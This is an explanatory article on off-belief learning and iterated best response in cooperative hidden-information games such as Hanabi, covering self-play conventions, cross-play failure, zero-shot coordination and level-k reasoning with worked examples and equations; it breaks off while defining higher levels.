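# Off-belief learning and iterated best response in cooperative games with hidden information

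## Why do teams that learn together fail with strangers?

Off-belief learning is a method for training artificial agents to play cooperative games in which each player knows things that the others do not. Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced it in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) because agents that learn a game together often play very well with one another but very badly with anyone else. During training, they settle on private signals that outsiders can't read. An agent trained with off-belief learning instead interprets earlier moves as if they came from a fixed, known rule of play, and plans its own moves on that basis.

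### Games in which nobody sees everything

Researchers model these games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. The state s includes every fact about the game at a given moment. In a card game, it includes all the hands, the order of the deck and the cards on the table. Player i sees only part of the state, the observation Ωⁱ(s). When a player takes an action a, the rules determine the probability of each possible next state, and the whole team receives a shared reward R(s, a). Nobody can gain at a teammate's expense, so the difficulty comes from the missing information and the need to coordinate. Hu and colleagues study games in which players take turns and play ends after a limited number of steps.

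The full record of a game up to time t is its trajectory, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, sₜ). Each player has only an action-observation history, τⁱ = (Ωⁱ(s₁), a₁, …, Ωⁱ(sₜ)), which contains everything it has seen and done so far, including the actions it has seen its teammates take. Two players usually have different histories. A policy πⁱ(a | τⁱ) gives the probability that player i takes each action a after history τⁱ. The players' policies together form a joint policy π, whose score J(π) is the average total reward per game.

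The usual test case is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for artificial intelligence. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold five cards each (four in games of four or five players) and see every hand but their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5.

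On its turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in one teammate's hand that matches it. At least one card must match. A hint uses up one of eight hint tokens that the team shares.
- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws a new one and recovers a hint token.
- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins the stack. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

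Completing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, the team loses its third life, or each player has had one last turn after the deck runs out. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum is 25, but a team that loses all three lives scores zero. Some researchers let such a team keep its points instead. Bard and colleagues suggest that this choice may matter little for teammates who have trained together but a good deal for those who have not.

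A team can give at most 29 hints in a game, according to the same paper, and there are 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank to find out. One hint can apply to several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify everything. A team that infers more from a hint than its literal meaning will therefore score higher.

### What a hint says and what it means

Suppose a player's partner points at a single card in the player's hand and says it is green. The green stack is empty and no other green card is in view. The card could be any of the ten green cards, and only the three 1s are playable, so it is playable with probability 0.3. This probability follows from the hint's literal content, the rules and the visible cards, regardless of who gave the hint or why.

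Now suppose the partner names a colour only when the card can be played at once. The same hint then guarantees that the play will succeed, so "green" has come to mean "play this card". This extra meaning is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the term from the philosopher David Lewis and uses it for regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. To interpret a convention, a player has to infer why its partner chose the action, which depends on the partner's policy.

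Bayes' rule shows exactly how. Let q₁ be the probability that the partner gives this hint when the card is playable, and q₀ the probability that it does so when the card is not. Then

P(playable | hint) = 0.3 q₁ / (0.3 q₁ + 0.7 q₀).

If the partner is equally likely to give the hint whether or not the card is playable, q₁ and q₀ cancel and the probability that it is playable stays at 0.3. If the partner never points at an unplayable card, q₀ is zero and the probability is 1. If the partner uses colour hints only for cards worth keeping for later, q₁ is zero and so is the probability. The player sees the same hint in all three cases, but playing the card is certain to earn a point in the second and lose a life in the third.

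The value of an action-observation history depends on how the players acted to reach it. Given a full trajectory τ, a policy's expected future reward is well defined. But player i knows only its own history τⁱ, so it has to average over all the trajectories consistent with τⁱ, weighting each by its probability. Those weights are the player's belief, B_π(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π), and they depend on π, the policy that the players followed up to that point. Hu and colleagues make this point before they define anything else, and they build their method on it.

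Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a general rule for how a player updates its beliefs after a partner acts. The player multiplies its belief in each possible trajectory by the probability of that action there under the partner's policy, then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one. The player can learn from the action only through the partner's policy. If the partner acts entirely at random, the player multiplies every belief by the same factor, so its beliefs don't change after rescaling.

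Human players rely heavily on conventions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, analyzed 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on an online Hanabi site. Based on the literal content of hints alone, the plays had an average 31.4% chance of failing, but only 5.3% failed. The difference shows that partners' choices of hints conveyed more than the hints' literal content. It does not prove that they shared a code, since a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap. The site's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so casual players probably use fewer.

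### How self-play makes its own meanings

Artificial agents usually have no such guide. They are commonly trained by self-play, in which one training run controls every player and adjusts all their policies to raise the team's score. Any conventions they use must come from that process.

Early in training, a green hint means nothing beyond its literal content. By accident, the sender gives it slightly more often for playable cards, say with probability q₁ = 0.22, than for unplayable ones, with q₀ = 0.18. A card with a green hint is then playable about 34% of the time instead of 30%, so the receiver learns to play such cards slightly more often. Once the receiver tends to play them, a green hint on an unplayable card loses lives, and the sender learns to stop giving it. As q₀ falls, playing a hinted card becomes safer. Eventually the hint means "play this card", and each player is right to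 follow this convention because the other does.

This meaning depends only on the pair. If the first accident had gone differently, the same process could have settled on "keep this card", or on an instruction about a different card, perhaps with an equally good score. Further conventions can then build on the first. For example, Hu and colleagues describe a player who signals that something else is more urgent by not playing a card that a hint has marked as playable.

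Separate training runs do produce different conventions. Bard and colleagues trained agents independently and found that one used colour hints to signal that its partner could probably discard their fourth card, while another used the different colours to indicate which card to play. The agents scored 20 or more with their own training partners but much less with each other, and some scored close to zero in every mixed pair.

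Self-play's successes in chess, Go and poker were in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game can have several equilibria (sets of policies where no player gains by changing its policy alone), but each player can follow a different one without doing worse. This is not guaranteed in cooperative games. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course. A pair that trains together learns either to swerve left or to swerve right, and both work, but robots from different pairs crash half the time.

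### Measuring the failure

The self-play score of a team cannot reveal any of this, because it only ever pairs an agent with the partners it trained with. Cross-play puts together agents from separate training runs. For two players and two runs A and B, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the cross-play score as

½ [ J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²) ],

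so that each run supplies the first player once and the second player once. Averaging over all pairs of different runs gives a score for the training method. If it falls far below the average self-play score, the agents depend on conventions peculiar to their own run.

The best-known example is the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a self-play method that Hu and Foerster introduced. Learning agents have to try random actions to discover better ones, but this randomness makes their actions less informative when teammates update their beliefs. During training only, SAD therefore also shows teammates the action an agent would have taken if it weren't experimenting. SAD set a new best for learned Hanabi play among agents that train together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, then trained twelve SAD agents and ran 10,000 games for every pairing. The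 agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 with each other.

In one of the misreadings behind that number, an agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Just three failed plays end a game. Fukushima and Puphal observe that a drop in score shows that a convention existed but not what it was. Researchers find examples like this one by going through the agents' responses hint by hint.

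SAD's collapse is an extreme case. The twelve agents differed in network design as well as random seed, with three seeds for each of four designs. When the same researchers also trained the agents to predict which of their cards were playable or safe to discard, the cross-play score rose to 17.65 with no loss in self-play. Still, a good cross-play score did not guarantee success with people. In a small test, twenty members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with a self-play agent that the researchers had picked for its cross-play score. That agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed, but averaged 9.15 with the club members, even though the human pairs kept their points when they ran out of lives, which happened in 85% of the games.

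As of late 2026, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores can nearly disappear in two-player Hanabi. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard self-play method scores 24.53 with its training partners and 15.63 in cross-play. With a stronger reward for varied behaviour, it scores 24.48 and 24.43. Other games remain harder for self-play. In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, the standard method scores 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play, and the stronger reward raises the cross-play score only to 4.1. The problem can also arise without joint training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), language models used a lamp to signal whether they saw a cat or a dog. The default meaning of a lit lamp was "cat" for Gemini 3 Pro and "dog" for GPT-5.2.

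### The zero-shot coordination problem

Training an agent with every partner it might meet is impractical. The Other-Play paper therefore poses the zero-shot coordination problem, in which several designers must each build an agent for a game they do not yet know. They can agree on a learning rule beforehand, but they cannot consult one another once they know the game. The problem is to find a rule that lets their agents play well together the first time they meet.

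Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point when paired with itself. Two agents trained independently match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Since only their names distinguish the nine levers, an agent meant to play with strangers should pull the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose. Treutlein and colleagues use a version of this game to separate zero-shot coordination, which assumes that the partners have also prepared for strangers, from ad hoc teamwork, where an agent learns to do well with a given population of partners. If that population came from self-play, the best an agent can do is pick one of the nine levers at random.

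The first formulation of the problem let designers share a complete algorithm, provided they shared no labels for the game's actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an optimal algorithm under those terms still breaks ties in an arbitrary way that everyone has to adopt in advance, which is the kind of prior arrangement the problem was supposed to exclude. They proposed that designers share only the high-level idea of a learning algorithm, and no code, parameters or random seeds.

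Researchers rarely have several teams write the same algorithm from scratch. Instead, they run one program with different seeds and use cross-play between the runs as a substitute. Wolski and colleagues tested this substitute in the game Yokai with eleven variants of Other-Play, a method that stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different variants. This suggests the substitute works for Other-Play in Yokai, but nobody has yet run the same check on off-belief learning.

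Hanabi has no equivalent of the single safe lever, but its hints have literal meanings. The rules define what the hint "green" means, and the definition is the same in every training run, so two agents that have never met can at least agree on that. Hu and colleagues started from this shared meaning.

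## What does off-belief learning compute?

Off-belief learning takes a reference policy π₀, a fixed rule of play that every player knows, and computes a new policy π₁ from it. On each turn, a player following π₁ works out how likely each hidden state would be if everyone had followed π₀ up to that point. Using those probabilities, the player picks the action with the highest expected score if everyone follows π₁ from then on.

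The assumption about the past is usually false. When two π₁ players meet, both have been playing π₁, yet each interprets the other's moves as if π₀ had produced them. Meta AI's *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* (2022), a summary of the method for general readers, describes π₀ as the policy that agents can always assume of one another, however they actually play. A shared π₀ is useful because it lets agents draw the same conclusions from the same moves, even when separate training runs have led them to different policies.

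Off-belief learning prevents a sender's accidental habit from turning the green hint into an instruction, because the receiver takes the probability of the hint from π₀ rather than from the sender's actual play. If π₀ picks actions at random, that probability is the same whether or not the card is playable. The receiver's estimate that the card is playable therefore stays at 30% whatever the sender does, and the sender gains nothing by building on its habit.

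### The equations

Player i's belief is now B_π₀(τ | τⁱ), which assumes that everyone has followed π₀. Let V^π₁(τ) be the expected future reward when the game has reached τ and everyone plays π₁ from that point. Player i does not know τ, so Hu and colleagues average over the belief:

V^π₀→π₁(τⁱ) = Σ_τ B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) V^π₁(τ).

"Off-Belief Learning" defines a counterfactual value as the future reward the team would expect if it had reached τⁱ by playing π₀ and then switched to π₁.

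To choose a move, the player needs a value for each possible action a:

Q^π₀→π₁(a | τⁱ) = Σ_τ B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) [ R(s, a) + Σ_τ′ P(τ′ | τ, a) V^π₁(τ′) ].

Here s is the current state, the last entry in τ, and R(s, a) is the team's immediate reward. The trajectory τ′ is one step longer than τ, and P(τ′ | τ, a) is the probability, under the rules of the game, that action a leads from τ to τ′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected reward from the rest of the game, averaged over everything the player cannot see.

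A softmax function turns these values into a policy:

π₁(a | τⁱ) = exp(Q^π₀→π₁(a | τⁱ) / T) / Σ_a′ exp(Q^π₀→π₁(a′ | τⁱ) / T).

The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ available to the player, so the probabilities add up to one. The temperature T controls how strongly the player favours better actions. If one action is worth a point more than another, the player takes it about 2.7 times as often at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the probability that the player takes the best action approaches one.

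The value of an action depends on how π₁ will play later, so in a game that ends, a program can compute π₁ by starting with the last move and working backwards one turn at a time. The beliefs it needs depend only on π₀, so it can compute them before computing π₁. Off-belief learning therefore gives just one π₁ for each π₀ and each temperature above zero. In self-play, the beliefs and the policy depend on each other, so the program can't compute the beliefs first, and more than one combination of beliefs and policy can be consistent.

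### How a player expects its own moves to be read

A player chooses each move using π₁, but once the move is made, every player treats it as if π₀ had chosen it.

The equation for Q already includes this shift. V^π₁(τ′) is the value of continuing with π₁, and the next player to follow π₁ will use the belief B_π₀ for a history that now contains the action a. The partner will therefore interpret a as π₀'s choice. A player considering a takes this into account, so it predicts the partner's reply correctly and would expect any code it had devised to fail.

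Meta AI illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a red or blue card, and Bob, who cannot see it, has to guess its colour. A correct guess wins $5. Alice can send Bob the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Suppose she starts by sending 1 for blue and 2 for red. Bob treats the number as random, so he is right half the time and they earn $2.50 on average. If she shows him the card, they earn $4. A pair with an agreed code would earn $5, but Bob will never act on a number, so Alice learns to pay to show him the card.

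### Grounded beliefs

The character of π₁ depends on the choice of π₀. Hu and colleagues begin with a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and they call the resulting π₁ level 1. A level-1 player uses what it has observed but infers nothing from its partners' reasons for acting. The corresponding belief is the grounded belief:

B_G(τ | τⁱ) ∝ P(τ) Π_k P(oⁱ_k | τ).

The sign ∝ means that the player rescales the results so that they add up to one. P(τ) is the weight of τ before the player observes anything, which comes from the deal and other chance events. The observation oⁱ_k is what player i saw at step k, and Π_k multiplies the terms for all steps so far. In Hanabi, each of these terms is 1 if τ would have produced that observation and 0 otherwise, so the player discards every trajectory that contradicts what it has seen and keeps the others in their original proportions. The 0.3 chance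 that the lone green card is playable is a grounded probability.

Bayes' rule shows why a random π₀ leads to this belief. The belief under any π₀ has one further factor, which is the probability that π₀ would have chosen the past actions:

B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) ∝ P(τ) Π_k P(oⁱ_k | τ) Π_k π₀(a_k | τʲ_k),

where j is the player who took action a_k and τʲ_k is the history that player had at the time. Player i knows its own history, so its own past actions contribute the same amount to every trajectory. Its partners' actions can contribute different amounts, because in different trajectories the partners see different things. If π₀ is random, however, the last factor is equal for all trajectories and drops out. The argument does not need the actions to be equally likely. Hu and colleagues prove the result for any policy with fixed action probabilities, and also for policies that depend only on what everyone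 can see.

In Hanabi, however, hints from a player who chooses uniformly among the legal moves reveal slightly more than their literal content. The rules forbid a hint that matches no card, so the number of legal hints depends on the receiver's hand. The player gives any particular legal hint a little more often when fewer are available.

Hu and colleagues define an optimal grounded policy as one that takes the action with the highest expected reward at every history, given the grounded belief and assuming everyone continues with the same policy. Level 1 becomes such a policy as T approaches zero. Many grounded policies are poor. For example, a Hanabi player who always discards its oldest card infers nothing from its partner's motives, but scores zero. According to Meta AI, off-belief learning can find the best grounded policy because it fixes how players interpret the past while jointly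 optimising their current play.

### Informing a partner without a code

A level-1 player still communicates. When π₀ is random, the receiver infers nothing from a partner's reasons for giving a hint, but it still learns the hint's literal content, which it observes directly.

Suppose a level-1 player sees that its partner holds a green 1 and that the green stack is empty. The player can hint that the card is green and later that it is a 1. The partner then knows what the card is and can play it. The hinting player's Q-value includes the point the team will earn, so the player has a reason to spend hint tokens on identifying the card.

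Cui, Hu and colleagues write in *Off-Team Learning* (2022) that a policy built on a random π₀ "has no incentive to communicate private information", because players will reinterpret everything it does as π₀'s behaviour. This is true of information that a player could convey only through its choice of action, but it is too strong as a general statement, because a level-1 player will give up some reward to reveal a fact directly to its partner.

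Ignoring motives is a disadvantage because real partners have them. Suppose a level-1 sender points out a lone green card with probability 0.4 when it is playable and 0.05 when it is not. If the card had a 30% chance of being playable before the hint, Bayes' rule raises that to 77% afterward. The level-1 receiver still uses 30%, so it may not play a playable card. Later levels can recover some of this loss by taking level 1 as the new reference policy.

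Measurements from Hanabi fit this account. Fukushima and Puphal found that level-1 agents' plays failed only 1.57 percentage points less often than would be expected from the literal information alone, compared with 21.68 points at level 5. The small difference at level 1 does not prove that those agents' hints carry no extra meaning, because no difference can appear when the literal information already guarantees that a play will succeed.

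Hu and colleagues explain that calculating the grounded belief and giving it to an ordinary self-play agent as an extra input would not prevent conventions. The agent would still learn from rewards in real games, where the sender's habits are related to the receiver's cards. It could learn that "green, 30% playable" is in practice a safe play, and would then no longer treat the 30% as the chance that the card is playable. Off-belief learning avoids this by changing the values the agent learns. It averages them over the states that would be likely under π₀, so the sender's actual habits have no influence.

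### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues designed a small game that offers both a free signal with no fixed meaning and a costly way to show the truth. It is the game in which Hayler and colleagues later found language models interpreting a lit lamp in opposite ways. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is on the other side of a barrier and cannot see it. Alice moves first and has four options:

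- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost;
- leave the light off, also at no cost;
- lift the barrier, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the pet;
- bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1.

If Alice has not bailed out, Bob sees whether the light is on and, if the barrier is gone, which pet is there. He can bail out for 0.5 points or guess the pet. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice and Bob share all rewards.

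To find level 1, start with Bob, who moves last. Suppose that the barrier is down and the light is on. The random reference policy turns on the light a quarter of the time for either pet, so Bob's belief is

P(cat | on) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ¼) = ½.

Guessing either "cat" or "dog" is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, and bailing is worth 0.5, so Bob bails. The same calculation applies when the light is off. If Alice has lifted the barrier, Bob sees the pet and names it for 10 points.

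Alice knows the pet and moves first, so she has no past actions to interpret. She only has to predict how Bob will respond to each option:

| Alice's action | Immediate reward | Bob's belief that the pet is a cat | Bob's response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the light on | 0 | ½ | Bails for 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave the light off | 0 | ½ | Bails for 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bail out | 1 | None needed | None | 1 |
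| Lift the barrier | −5 | 1 or 0, since he sees it | Names the pet for 10 | 5 |

Lifting the barrier is the best choice under these totals, which assume that T is close to zero. At T = 1, Bob sometimes guesses at random when he cannot see the pet, which reduces the value of the light to about 0.23. Alice still lifts the barrier about 97% of the time.

In self-play the light can be worth 10 points. If Bob thinks a guess is right with probability p, its expected value is 20p − 10, which exceeds the 0.5 he gets for bailing whenever p is above 0.525. A small chance difference in how Alice treats cats and dogs is therefore enough to start a code. Suppose she turns on the light for 27% of cats and 23% of dogs. When the light is on, the pet is then a cat with probability 0.54, and Bob does better to guess "cat" than to bail. Once he does, Alice can earn 10 points by turning on the light whenever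 she sees a cat. If she had happened to turn it on slightly more often for dogs, the light could have come to mean "dog" in the same way.

In the same example, the result depends heavily on π₀. If the reference policy turned on the light for 27% of cats and 23% of dogs, and left it off for 23% of cats and 27% of dogs, then at a temperature near zero Bob would guess "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. Alice would then turn on the light for every cat and leave it off for every dog, earning 10 points every time. Players in separate training runs would all arrive at this code, since they all started from the same π₀. Level 1 avoids such codes because its reference policy is random, not because the equations rule them out.

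Hu and colleagues tested this by training each method in ten independent runs and pairing the Alice from every run with the Bob from every run, for 100 pairings per method. The self-play agents learned to use the light. They scored +10 in about half the pairings, where Alice's and Bob's codes matched, and −10 in the rest. If exactly five runs had settled on each code, the pairings between different runs would average about −1.1, so those teams would have done better on average if Alice had always bailed out.

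The level-1 agents lifted the barrier and scored 5 points with their own training partners and with agents from other runs. That is half of what a matching self-play pair earns, but no pairing failed. Agents that learned the best response to a random partner bailed out for 1 point.

How many points a grounded team gives up depends on the penalty for lifting the barrier. With a penalty of c points instead of 5, lifting it would be worth 10 − c. If c were above 9, the level-1 policy would bail out for 1 point, while a pair with a shared code would still earn 10.

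The loss can also grow when the same partners play repeatedly. Hayler and colleagues use a ten-round version of the game, with levers and symbols in place of pets and a light. Taking the safe option every round earns 50 points. If the partners instead used the outcome of the first round to establish a code, they could earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning with a random reference policy would discard any such code, because it treats the partner's earlier signals as random too. A level-1 team would keep spending points to reveal the answer, even after several rounds of signals that matched it perfectly.

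## How does it differ from ordinary iterated best response?

Off-belief learning builds each policy from an earlier one, and older methods do the same. The plainest of them is iterated best response. A player starts from some policy π₀, assumes that its partners will follow it, and finds the policy that scores highest alongside them. It then assumes that its partners follow this new policy and optimises again. If J(π, π′) is the average score when one player follows π and the others follow π′, round k computes

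π_k = argmax_π J(π, π_{k−1}),

which is the policy π with the highest J. The partners never change during a round, so the learner can treat them as part of the game's rules and use any method for training a single agent.

### Models of how people reason

Economists use this procedure to describe people facing a new game. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the group's average won. If p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. Nagel proposed that people stop reasoning well before they reach zero. Someone who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of 50, picks 50p. Someone who expects the others to pick 50p picks 50p², and so on. With p = 2/3, these steps give 33, 22 and 15.

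In the first round, when p was 1/2 or 2/3, almost half the choices were near the first or second step and nobody chose zero. Across all sessions, only 6 to 10% of choices were at the third step or beyond.

This is the level-k model, in which a level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k−1. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) changed that assumption so that a player at step k expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in their actual proportions. The share of people at step k follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the average number of steps. A λ of about 1.5 fits data from many games. At that value, a player at step 2 expects 40% of the others to act at random and 60% to be at step 1.

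One reason to prefer the mixture is that replying only to the level directly below can lead to endless cycles. Camerer and colleagues consider a game in which people decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise, while those who stay out earn 0.5. Suppose there is room for fewer than half the players. Level 0 players enter half the time, so level 1 players expect too many entrants and stay out. Level 2 players expect an empty market and enter, level 3 players expect too many entrants and stay out, and the levels keep alternating. In the mixture model, beliefs settle as k grows because high-level players are rare, so adding another level hardly changes the mix.

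Players with identical interests can cycle too. Suppose one of the two robots on a collision course goes left and the other goes right, and they crash. If each then replies to the other's last move, they swap directions and crash again, repeatedly. If only one robot changes at a time, they avoid each other on the next attempt. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives examples from two-player games with opposed interests, where repeated best responses reach an optimal policy when both players see everything but may never settle when they don't. A common remedy is fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past policies.

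Even when the levels settle, the result can depend on where they started. In a stag hunt, each player chooses between a safe option worth, say, 0.4 and a risky one worth 1 if everybody takes it and nothing otherwise. With two players, a random partner takes the risky option half the time, so the risky option is worth 0.5 on average and a step-1 player takes it. With three players, both random partners take it only a quarter of the time, so a step-1 player chooses the safe option. Camerer and colleagues show that every higher step makes the same choice as step 1. The three players therefore get 0.4 each, although each would get 1 if they all took the risky option.

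### Speakers and listeners

Linguists use similar hierarchies to explain how people communicate more than the literal meaning of their words. On hearing "Avery ate some of the cookies", most listeners conclude that Avery left a few, although the sentence would also be true if Avery had eaten them all. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, describe two common ways to model this. In iterated best response, the speaker chooses the words from which the current listener is most likely to recover the meaning, and the listener chooses the meaning for which the current speaker is most likely to use those words. The rational speech acts model replaces these all-or-nothing choices with probabilities:

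L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) p(m)

S(u | m) ∝ (L(m | u) / c(u))^α

L is the listener's policy, S is the speaker's policy, m is a meaning, and u is an utterance. The prior p(m) is how likely the meaning is before anyone speaks, c(u) is the cost of the utterance, and α controls how strongly the speaker favours effective utterances.

Suppose that "none", "some but not all" and "all" are equally likely meanings, that every word takes the same effort to say and that α = 1. A literal listener who hears "some" gives probability ½ each to "some but not all" and "all". A speaker who means "all" says "all" two-thirds of the time, because this listener always understands it, and "some" one-third of the time. A speaker who means "some but not all" can truthfully say only "some". A listener who reasons about this speaker raises the probability of "some but not all" to 1 / (1 + ⅓), or 75%. Under iterated best response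 it rises to 100%, because a speaker who means "all" never says "some".

Jacob and colleagues point out that both models are sensitive to the starting policy and their convergence is poorly understood. Hu and colleagues see off-belief learning as a relative of rational speech acts that can handle long games in which players communicate through the same moves they use to play. In a game with one message and one reply, the two hierarchies advance in the same order. The level-1 receiver takes the message literally, the level-1 sender plans for that receiver, and the level-2 receiver reasons about that sender.

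### Level-k reasoning in Hanabi

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, applied the level-k model to two-player Hanabi and compared two ways of training it. In sequential training, they trained level 1 with a random partner for 24 hours and froze it, then trained level 2 with the frozen level 1 for another 24 hours, and so on up to level 5. In synchronous training, they trained all five levels at once for 24 hours, and each level fetched the latest version of the level below every 50 training updates.

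The average scores from five training runs were:

| Level | Sequential, self-play | Sequential, cross-play | Synchronous, self-play | Synchronous, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.95 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 10.36 | 10.08 | 14.97 | 15.67 |
| 3 | 13.32 | 13.10 | 20.00 | 20.67 |
| 4 | 15.63 | 14.18 | 21.28 | 21.05 |
| 5 | 16.97 | 17.17 | 22.29 | 22.14 |

The sequential agents' cross-play scores are close to their self-play scores, but the agents do worse with lower-level partners they did not train with. Level-5 agents, which train to play with level 4, scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent from their own training and 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with their training partner and in 19.8% of games with the others, although the second figure is uncertain by 18 percentage points either way. In over 90% of the lost games, the agent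 expected to gain from playing a card and to lose from the safe alternatives. Cui and colleagues take such senseless estimates as a sign that the agent had reached situations its training did not cover.

For the synchronous agents, the corresponding scores were 23.47 and 23.16, and they lost all their lives in only 0.6% of games with unfamiliar level-4 partners. Cui and colleagues attribute this to partners changing during training. Every level acts almost at random early on and becomes more predictable as its estimates improve. A learner that meets all these versions sees more situations, and it can infer less from any one action because different versions use the action differently. To check this, the researchers trained a program to guess hidden cards from the play of level-1 agents. Its cross-entropy error was 1.58 when it observed only the final agent and 1.70 when it observed versions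 from throughout training. Learners in the synchronous hierarchy therefore had to rely more on the literal content of hints.

The researchers also trained an agent to respond to the whole hierarchy at once, with about 37% of its partners coming from each of the top two levels. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with a human proxy, a program trained on records of human games. A synchronous version of the cognitive hierarchy model scored lower, at 21.42 and 14.59. Most of its partners came from levels 1 and 2, whose hints are less reliable, which probably gave it less reason to hint.

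Cui and colleagues describe level-k training's score of 16.59 with a human proxy as the best result, compared with 16.00 for off-belief learning at level 4. Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for off-belief learning at that level, which would reverse the order. Off-belief learning also has the higher cross-play score, 23.76, but it needs a simulator that can continue the game from imagined hands, while level-k training needs only ordinary games.

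### Only the past stays fixed

Suppose both methods start from the same random π₀. At level 1, both then hold the same belief about the hidden state, because both interpret past moves as random. The difference lies in how they value the rest of the game. For a best response, the value of an action is

Q(a | τⁱ) = Σ_τ B_π₀(τ | τⁱ) [ R(s, a) + Σ_τ′ P(τ′ | τ, a) V^(π₁, π₀)(τ′) ],

where V^(π₁, π₀) is the expected future reward if the learner follows π₁ and its partners continue with π₀. Off-belief learning replaces that term with V^π₁, the expected future reward if everyone follows π₁. The rest of the equation is the same.

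This one change decides what Alice does in the cat-and-dog game, where she can send a free light signal, pay 5 points to show Bob the pet, or bail out for 1. A random Bob names the right pet, names the wrong pet and bails out with probability ⅓ each, even when the pet is in full view. Lifting the barrier for him is therefore worth

−5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ −4.8.

Using the light is worth about 0.17, so the best response is to bail out. Off-belief learning values lifting the barrier at 5 points because it assumes Bob will use what he sees. Bob's level-1 policy is the same under both methods because he moves last and has no future partner moves to predict.

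Hu and colleagues argue that cognitive hierarchies cannot learn optimal grounded policies in many settings. Only first-level players treat past actions as uninformative, and they also expect their partners to keep acting at random. In the experiment, the levels above the first went directly from bailing out to arbitrary codes using the light, which scored +10 or −10 depending on the pairing, and never settled on removing the barrier.

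The hierarchy does better in this game when it is calculated exactly. A level-1 Bob ignores the light, so a level-2 Alice who replies to him should lift the barrier for 5 points. She should also lift it if she expects the mixture of 40% random Bobs and 60% level-1 Bobs, because lifting it is then worth 0.4 × (−4.83) + 0.6 × 5 ≈ 1.07, just above the 1 point for bailing out. The codes at level 2 must therefore have come from the training process, perhaps from small errors in the values that Bob had learned. The definition itself implies only a delay of one level.

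That delay grows with the length of the game, and hidden information doesn't cause it. If Bob can see the pet from the start, Alice doesn't need to signal and only has to leave the decision to him. Level 1 of off-belief learning does this and earns 10 points. The best response to a random Bob is still to bail out, because his guess is worth only 0.17 points on average, so iterated best response needs a second level to correct the mistake.

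When every player sees the whole state, off-belief learning does not have to infer anything hidden from past moves, so at a temperature near zero it finds the optimal policy at level 1. With iterated best response, level 1 is guaranteed to get only the last move right, level 2 the last two, and so on. Hu and colleagues conclude that a cognitive hierarchy generally needs as many levels as the game has moves.

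The two methods also leave a team with different mistaken assumptions. Two level-5 agents trained by best response and playing together each expect a level-4 partner for the entire game. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) warns that a level-k agent may do badly with a partner at any level other than k−1. The sequential level-5 Hanabi agent, for example, scored 22.77 with its own level 4 but only 16.97 with a copy of itself. Two agents at the same level of off-belief learning predict each other's future play correctly and are mistaken only about the policy behind the earlier moves.

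### How the levels build on one another

To obtain level 2, a designer runs off-belief learning again with level 1 as the reference policy. Level 3 uses level 2, and so on:

π_k(a | τⁱ) ∝ exp(Q^π_{k−1}→π_k(a | τⁱ) / T).

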